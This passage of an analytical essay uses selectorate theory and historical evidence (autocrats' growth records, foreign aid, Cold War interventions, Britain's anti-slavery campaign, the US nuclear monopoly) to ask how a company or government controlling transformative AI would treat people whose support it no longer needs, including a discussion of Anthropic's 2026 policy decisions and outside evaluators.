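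A public-spirited company might well have done the same thing. Suppose that such a company would have dropped the promise 60% of the time in Anthropic's position, and a self-interested one 90% of the time. (These rates are invented.) If the two kinds of company were equally likely beforehand, the decision would reduce the chance that Anthropic was public-spirited from 50% to 40%.

The two explanations differ on what Anthropic would do if rivals could reliably pause together. If it objected only to pausing alone, it should accept a pause even if it had a lot to lose. If it simply found the promise too burdensome, it would look for another reason to continue. Amodei's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* fits the first, more favourable explanation, but he gave up little by signing.

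Under either explanation, the original promise was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do in 2026. Someone who trusted the company's values could still have been wrong to rely on the promise, because even a sincere company may change its policy when its circumstances change.

### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic made a more expensive decision in early 2026, in a dispute with the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). According to an employees' letter quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, the department wanted permission to use AI models for mass surveillance within the United States and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government ended its contract.

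Anthropic lost a contract by refusing, which makes the refusal better evidence of its values than a statement of principle would be. But the refusal may also have pleased people the company needed. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed the letter urging their own employers to refuse as well. If researchers at rival companies felt that strongly, Anthropic might have lost some of its own researchers by giving way, or found it harder to hire new ones. The refusal could have come from principle, from dependence on staff or from both. If AI later replaced those researchers, principle would be the only one of these reasons left for refusing.

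The dispute also shows a limit to a supplier's influence over a government. The department needed a capable AI model, but not necessarily Anthropic's. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The government was like a leader who needs one supporter and has several to choose from, so it could replace the one who refused.

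In their letter, the employees accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. If every capable supplier had refused, the department would have had to accept their limits, develop its own model or force a company to cooperate.

A company with a large lead over its rivals would have more power to refuse a government that wanted to misuse AI, which could protect the public. But the government would also find it harder to restrain that company, because punishing it could mean losing the best available system. Keeping several suppliers limits each company's power but makes it easier for the government to find one that will cooperate.

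### Outside evaluators and audits

Outsiders could take over some of the scrutiny that researchers now provide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that evaluators from other organisations work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

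Evaluators inside a company could see test results that the company would rather not publish, which would make its record harder to falsify. But they can restrain the leader only if the leader needs something from them. Under a voluntary arrangement, their main power is to publish or report what they find. Their reports matter while customers might leave, employees might resign or a government might intervene in response. A company that no longer needed any of them could ignore a bad report.

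Financial audits have more force because American law requires listed companies to file audited accounts. But the company usually pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to offend it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen supplied many of the cases in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's study of fraud. It also audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. An AI evaluator that relied on one company for income or access could have a similar conflict of interest. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators and charging all the companies for them.

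A company can also undo arrangements it makes for itself. After Fiorina left, Hewlett-Packard's directors separated the posts of chair and chief executive, presumably to protect themselves from a powerful successor, but Mark Hurd, who succeeded her, later held both. OpenAI kept its nonprofit oversight when it restructured in October 2025, according to People Matters. But the events of 2023 showed that directors with formal control may be unable to use it if they control nothing that staff and investors need.

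A law could require an evaluator's approval before a company released a new model. This would constrain a company that needed customers, but one with transformative AI might gain more from using the model internally than from selling it. The requirement would therefore also have to cover training and internal use. To enforce it, a government would need some power over the company that did not depend on the company's AI, such as the ability to cut off its supply of chips or electricity.

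## How rulers treat people whose support they do not need

If AI meant that a leader no longer needed the support of any voter, soldier, employee or regulator, selectorate theory would not predict what the leader did next. No ruler has ever been in that position, so the nearest evidence comes from autocrats with few essential supporters and from governments dealing with foreigners, who have no say in whether those governments stay in power.

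### What autocrats have done with the surplus

Mobutu stole much of the surplus that his small coalition left him, while Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping used theirs to benefit the public. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, the theory's founders grouped Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines with Mobutu. They gave Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, as an example of a leader who meant well but had bad ideas. They also said that people tend to remember the successes and overlook the rest.

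Nkrumah expanded schooling and built a huge hydroelectric dam. He also built state factories, many of which ran far below capacity, and he raised money by paying cocoa farmers much less than the world price. When the army and police overthrew him in 1966, Ghana was deep in debt. AI might supply better advice, which could have helped Nkrumah but would not have changed how much Marcos wanted to steal.

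Nkrumah, Lee and Deng all spent on the public, but they were harsh toward people who stood in their way. Nkrumah jailed opponents without trial and made Ghana a one-party state. Lee's government also held opponents for years without trial, and Deng sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989.

Lee and Deng still needed their people. Singapore had no natural resources, so Lee needed healthy, skilled workers to attract foreign companies. His party also had to win regular elections, though on terms that favoured it. Deng took over a party that the Cultural Revolution had discredited, and he needed farmers and workers to produce more. Their good policies may therefore owe as much to this dependence as to goodwill, and AI could replace the workers such rulers depend on.

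Statements of intent would not have helped an observer tell the good autocrats from the bad. According to *Political Virtue and Economic Leadership*, Lee and Marcos both said they were committed to strong public institutions, private property and growth with equity. Singapore became one of the richest countries in Asia, while the Philippines became known as the region's sick man.

### Growth after a leader's death

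The founders reported in the same talk that coalition size has no significant effect on a country's average growth rate. But growth swings widely in countries with small coalitions, especially when the leader changes, and stays fairly steady in countries with large ones. This suggests that individual leaders matter more where they need fewer people, but it is hard to test, because a recession can also force a leader out.

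Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. They used 57 deaths from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash is unlikely to depend on the economy. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then ranked that change against changes in the same country at other times. If leaders made no difference, the changes around their deaths would be no more unusual than the others.

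The table gives the probability of seeing changes as unusual as these if leaders made no difference, so a low figure is evidence that leaders mattered. In the last column, the five-year period after the death starts a year later, to leave out any brief disruption the death caused.

| Leaders who died in office | Number | Probability if leaders made no difference | Same, starting a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
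| All | 57 | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Democrats | 22 | 10.6% | 71.2% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Autocrats with political parties | 15 | 60.2% | 28.0% |
| Autocrats without political parties | 9 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Jones and Olken estimate that an autocrat who is one standard deviation better than average for growth raises annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. After ten years, the country would be about 23% richer than under an average autocrat. They found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986, though the end of a civil war also helped.

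These results fit the worked example, in which a leader who needed one bloc had far more freedom than a leader who needed eight. But the strongest result comes from only nine leaders, and the average change in growth across all 57 deaths was close to zero. Growth rose by about 0.4 percentage points a year after autocrats died and fell by about 0.5 after democrats died, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study is therefore evidence that autocrats differ greatly from one another, but it does not show that most of them are bad for growth.

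Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Growth varies so much from year to year that some autocrats will preside over a boom by luck. Rizio and Skali found no more autocrats with unusually good growth than luck would produce, but significantly more with unusually bad growth. Those with good growth had mostly inherited it, since growth was no better in the five or ten years after they took power than it had been before. Growth fell after those with bad growth took power.

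If that is right, freedom from constraint has hurt growth more than it has helped. The result is about autocrats as a group, so Lee or Deng may still have made a real difference. It also doesn't show what motivates autocrats, because a sincere leader with bad ideas can damage an economy as badly as a thief.

Good rulers are hard to identify. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth, much as researchers estimate a teacher's effect on test scores. Of 650 leaders with at least three years in office and complete growth data, only about 45 had an effect that they could distinguish from zero. The largest positive effect was that of Seretse Khama, who governed Botswana as a democracy. The most significant negative effect was that of General Raoul Cédras of Haiti, whose coup led foreign governments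 to impose crippling sanctions.

Easterly and Pennings found that average growth during a leader's time in office is almost useless as a measure of what the leader contributed. They credit a typical leader with only about a sixth of the difference between that average and normal growth, so a leader whose country grew three percentage points faster than normal would get credit for about half a point. Autocrats seemed to vary more in quality than democratic leaders, as Jones and Olken had found, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, which hides these differences in quality.

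An autocrat's choices are therefore much stronger evidence of character than economic results. Someone judging Deng in 1985 would have learned more from whom he rewarded, whom he punished and what he gave up than from China's growth rate.

### Foreigners and aid

Most people would be foreigners to whichever government controlled the most capable AI. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and Chinese citizens about 17%. A democracy's treatment of foreigners is therefore better evidence of how it would treat most of humanity than its treatment of its own voters.

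Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009) argue in *A Political Economy of Aid* that donors give foreign aid mostly to buy policy concessions, not out of generosity towards people who cannot vote for their leaders. The donor's leader wants a concession that pleases voters at home, and the recipient's leader wants money. A leader with few essential supporters can sell the concession cheaply, because compensating those supporters takes only a little of the money. Egypt's government made peace with Israel in 1979 despite opposition at home, and became one of the largest recipients of American aid. In their model, both leaders and the donor's citizens gain, but the recipient's citizens end up worse off, partly because aid helps their ruler stay in power.

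Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model on aid given between 1960 and 2001 by members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. As predicted, poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. Among recipients, however, those with larger coalitions and higher incomes received more. A donor who cared only about need would give more to the poorer ones. A donor buying concessions would have to pay more where the recipient's leader had more supporters to compensate. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that humanitarian motives played little part.

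This pattern shows how donors allocated aid, which may not be why voters supported giving it. It also spans the Cold War, when the United States and its allies paid many governments to side with them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, aid depended more on recipients' poverty and the quality of their policies. Donors then needed foreign dictators less and treated poor people somewhat better, which suggests that needing a ruler's cooperation can be bad for the people under that ruler. The AI argument would lead one to expect the opposite.

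### Foreigners and military intervention

*Intervention and Democracy* (Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, 2006) applies similar reasoning to war. A democratic leader who intervenes abroad has to produce something that voters at home value, such as a secure oil supply or help against an enemy. A dictator with few supporters can agree to provide it at once, while a foreign democracy would first have to consider its own voters. The intervening leader may therefore prefer a dictator. The paper found that military interventions did little if anything to improve democracy and often set it back.

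*Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008) extended the question to secret operations. It used declassified documents and histories of the Cold War to identify where the American and Soviet intelligence services had installed or propped up leaders. Of 127 countries, 24 had leaders who took power with the CIA's help and 16 had leaders who did so with the help of the KGB or its predecessor. The study compared democracy in each five-year period after an intervention with the level expected without one, given how democratic the country already was. American and Soviet interventions each reduced democracy by about 33%.

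That is striking evidence that a government that treats its own citizens well may not treat foreigners well. In selectorate theory, an American president's large coalition protects Americans, but it can harm foreigners if voters want something that a foreign dictator will supply. According to an article published by the Hoover Institution, Britain, France and Canada have done no better than the United States at creating democracies by force, though cause and effect are not always clear.

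Easterly and his colleagues studied only operations to install or protect leaders, so their comparison does not show that the two superpowers treated foreigners equally well. It leaves out American help in rebuilding Western Europe, for example. The Allied victory in 1945 also restored democracy in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but an article from Harvard's Belfer Center points out that these countries had been democracies before Germany occupied them, so they are poor evidence that outsiders can create one. West Germany and Japan are better examples. The Soviet Union imposed dictatorships on Eastern Europe in the same years. But the United States also needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, so its conduct towards Germany and Japan is another case shaped partly by its need for support.

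### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The best evidence that a powerful state will make large sacrifices for outsiders is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament banned British ships from the trade in 1807, and the navy then spent decades intercepting other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, including naval spending, lost trade and higher sugar prices. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign. The enslaved Africans had no vote in Britain, paid it no taxes and could offer its governments nothing in return.

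Several self-interested explanations compete with the moral one. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations were losing economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it. Once British planters could no longer import slaves, they had a reason to want the same restriction on their rivals in Cuba and Brazil. But Parliament began opening the British market to slave-grown sugar in 1846, against the planters' wishes, and the navy kept up its patrols for another two decades, which is hard to explain if the patrols mainly served the planters. Opening the market also showed that British concern for the enslaved had limits, since demand for cheap sugar encouraged the trade that the navy was trying to stop.

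Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's action against the slave trade to domestic politics. Evangelical and other Protestant reformers believed that slavery was a national sin for which God would punish Britain. Parliament was often closely divided, so governments needed the reformers' support and acted against the slave trade to get it. Hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom could not vote, had also signed petitions against the trade.

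On this account, enslaved people benefited because a British government needed the support of some people who cared about them. This is consistent with selectorate theory if supporters can want things for others as well as for themselves. But it makes the antislavery campaign much less reassuring about AI, because a controller who needed no supporters would have no reformers to satisfy, and outsiders would have to rely on the controller's conscience.

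### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to conquer anyone or to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, did favour threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The forum commenter who credited the United States with leaving other countries alone had this kind of restraint in mind.

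The atomic monopoly gave the United States less power than it may seem. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. An attack could have destroyed several Soviet cities without stopping the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Americans also wanted their soldiers home, and President Harry Truman faced an election in 1948. A leader who cared only about himself and his office could have decided against war for any of these reasons.

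Truman's conscience probably also played a part. After the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his approval, and according to a cabinet member's diary he said that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. This is some evidence of a limit that did not depend on American interests. However, he had already approved using the bombs against Japanese cities, so the limit was not firm.

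Nuclear weapons could destroy Moscow, but the United States would have needed millions of soldiers and officials to govern Russia. A monopoly on transformative AI would differ because AI might do the governing too. A government that held back in the 1940s because conquest was impractical would then lose one of its main reasons for restraint.

### Whether power corrupts

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is a claim about character. If he was right, even a controller that deserves its reputation for decency might not stay decent. The rival view is that power lets people act on the character they already have, so a good person would use it well.

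*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which one participant decided how to divide real money among a group. Leaders could choose options that gave themselves more but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 people, participants who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

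Other experiments support the rival view. In *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, 2001), some students sat in a professor's chair, to make them feel powerful, and others sat in a visitor's chair. The students then divided a set of tasks between themselves and somebody who had yet to arrive. In the professor's chair, students who generally felt responsible for other people's needs took on more of the work, while those who thought of relationships as exchanges left more of it for the other person. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) likewise found that power increased selfish behaviour mainly among people who saw being moral as less central to their identity.

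These findings are only a rough guide to rulers. The participants controlled small sums for an hour or so, knew that researchers were watching and had nothing to fear from losing power. Sitting in a professor's chair gives a person very little power, and many psychology experiments that rely on such subtle cues have failed when other researchers repeated them. The experiment with real money is more convincing because its leaders could take from their followers.

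Evidence from national leaders is no clearer. If power steadily corrupted them, the death of a long-serving leader should improve economic growth more than the death of one who recently took office. Jones and Olken looked for this pattern and did not find it. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found that leaders provide somewhat less the longer they stay in office, but they attribute this to supporters becoming cheaper to keep. A leader's conduct can therefore get worse without any change in character.

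Power may also distort what rulers believe. In Mao's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain that farmers needed to live on. Tens of millions died in the resulting famine. When Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. An honest AI adviser might have given Mao the true figures, but accurate information helps only if a ruler is willing to hear it, and a ruler could have an AI adviser retrained to be more agreeable.

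### Who wins power

Even if power does not change people, those who win it may be unusually selfish to begin with, because competition for office favours candidates who will do whatever it takes, including betraying allies. An average citizen's behaviour would then be a poor guide to a ruler's.

Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want to keep power, but not that they want it for selfish reasons. In the Harvard talk, the theory's founders pointed out that a leader who wants to carry out good policies also has to stay in office to do so. Such a leader may therefore fight as hard for office as one who wants to steal.

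Experiments suggest that the kind of person who seeks public office depends on what the office offers. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) paid students in Bangalore, India, according to the dice rolls they reported. Students who reported implausibly high totals were more likely to want government jobs. But in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) used a similar game in Denmark and found that the more honest students preferred public service. Corruption is far rarer in Denmark, so a government job there offers dishonest people less.

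Neither study was about rulers, but the comparison is worrying for AI. Control of transformative AI would be worth more than any political office has ever been, so it would attract people who want it for themselves. It would also attract idealists, and each group might think it had to be ruthless to stop the other.

Hereditary rulers provide a partial check, because they did not have to compete for power. Leopold II inherited his throne but was not a humane ruler of the Congo. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan, who also inherited his throne, pressed his reluctant subjects to accept an elected parliament and abdicated in 2006. But in the early 1990s his government had driven out around 100,000 members of a Nepali-speaking minority, whom he did not regard as his own people.

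### Leaders who give up power

The record of democratic leaders gives the public little reason to hope that a controller with transformative AI would eventually hand power back. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita described a master's thesis by a student who doubted that leaders cling to office. The student examined hundreds of democratic leaders and set aside those who had faced likely defeat, a term limit or a real illness. Only four had left without obvious pressure. One of them became the head of a European institution and another the chief executive of a huge company, so only two gave up power for no apparent reason.

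By contrast, Jones and Olken classified 131 of the 1,184 departures in their data between 1945 and 2000, or about 11%, as voluntary retirements. Another 178 leaders left because of term limits. The two counts differ at least partly because the student looked for hidden pressure behind each departure. That is sensible, but almost any leader has some opponent or bad poll, so a determined researcher could explain away nearly every retirement.

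Some leaders also keep their influence after giving up their title. Lee Kuan Yew stepped down as prime minister in 1990 but stayed in the cabinet until 2011, by which time his son had been prime minister for almost seven years. Deng gave up his last party post in 1989 and still set China's economic direction in 1992.

A leader can stay in office without ruling badly, and many have good reason to stay, because a successor might imprison or kill them. A controller whom nobody could overthrow might also be able to retire safely, if AI systems kept protecting it afterwards. But it would not face defeat, term limits or revolt, which account for most of the pressure that has made leaders leave. Bad rule has also ended with the ruler's death, as in Mozambique, but a ruler could instruct AI systems to continue the same policies afterwards.

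### Whether abundance would make generosity cheap

The most hopeful argument is that a secure ruler who cared about other people only a little might still provide for them. If AI made the world economy a hundred times as large, giving everyone today's average income would cost 1% of it.

Whether this works depends on how much the ruler wants for other purposes. Let Y be the size of the economy, with today's world output equal to 1. The ruler keeps c and gives the rest, G, to everyone else. Suppose that each doubling of c is worth the same to the ruler, so that the ruler's desires gradually fill up, and that the ruler gives other people's share a weight of 0.01. This ruler chooses c and G to maximise

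ln c + 0.01 ln G,

and gives away about 1% of the economy whatever its size. When Y is 1, the public receives about 0.01. When Y is 100, it receives about 0.99, or nearly the whole of today's world output.

A second ruler might value each extra unit it keeps as much as the one before. This ruler maximises c + 0.01 ln G and gives away exactly 0.01 whether Y is 1 or 100. The two rulers would behave almost identically in today's economy, but in the larger one the first would give the public about a hundred times as much as the second.

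A person's desire for food, houses and comfort has a limit, but there may be no limit to the desire to outdo a rival, or to have more computing power, a larger army or settlements on other planets. A controller that faced competitors could always find another use for the last 1%.

Aid again provides some evidence. In the early 1960s, the rich countries in the OECD's aid committee gave about 0.5% of their national income. By 2024 they were several times richer and gave more in total, but the share had fallen to about 0.33%. This puts them somewhere between the two imaginary rulers. All American aid had cost less than 0.25% of national income, but in 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, and the people who lost by the closure had no vote there.

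Abundance might still be enough if several people or governments controlled AI, because only some of them would have to be generous. If a hundred controllers had equal shares of an economy a hundred times as large as today's, each would have as much as the whole world produces now, and ten of them could support everyone by giving away a tenth of their shares. But the other controllers would have to let the help through. During North Korea's famine in the 1990s, foreign governments and charities sent food, and Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew in 1998 because officials would not let it reach the people in greatest need.

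The argument also depends on the ruler bearing nobody ill will. AI would make surveillance and repression cheaper along with food and medicine, so slight malice could do as much harm as slight goodwill could do good. Some of what people want from a government, such as a free press and the right to criticise the ruler, costs little in any economy. A completely secure ruler would have nothing to fear from these freedoms, which supports the hopeful view, but might still forbid criticism out of dislike for it.

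Finally, people with no influence over a generous ruler would have no way to make the generosity last. If each new ruler had a 90% chance of being generous, the chance of five generous rulers in a row would be only about 59%. The first ruler could try to bind the others by building AI systems that kept providing for everyone and that no successor could change, but this would require giving up some of the ruler's own power.
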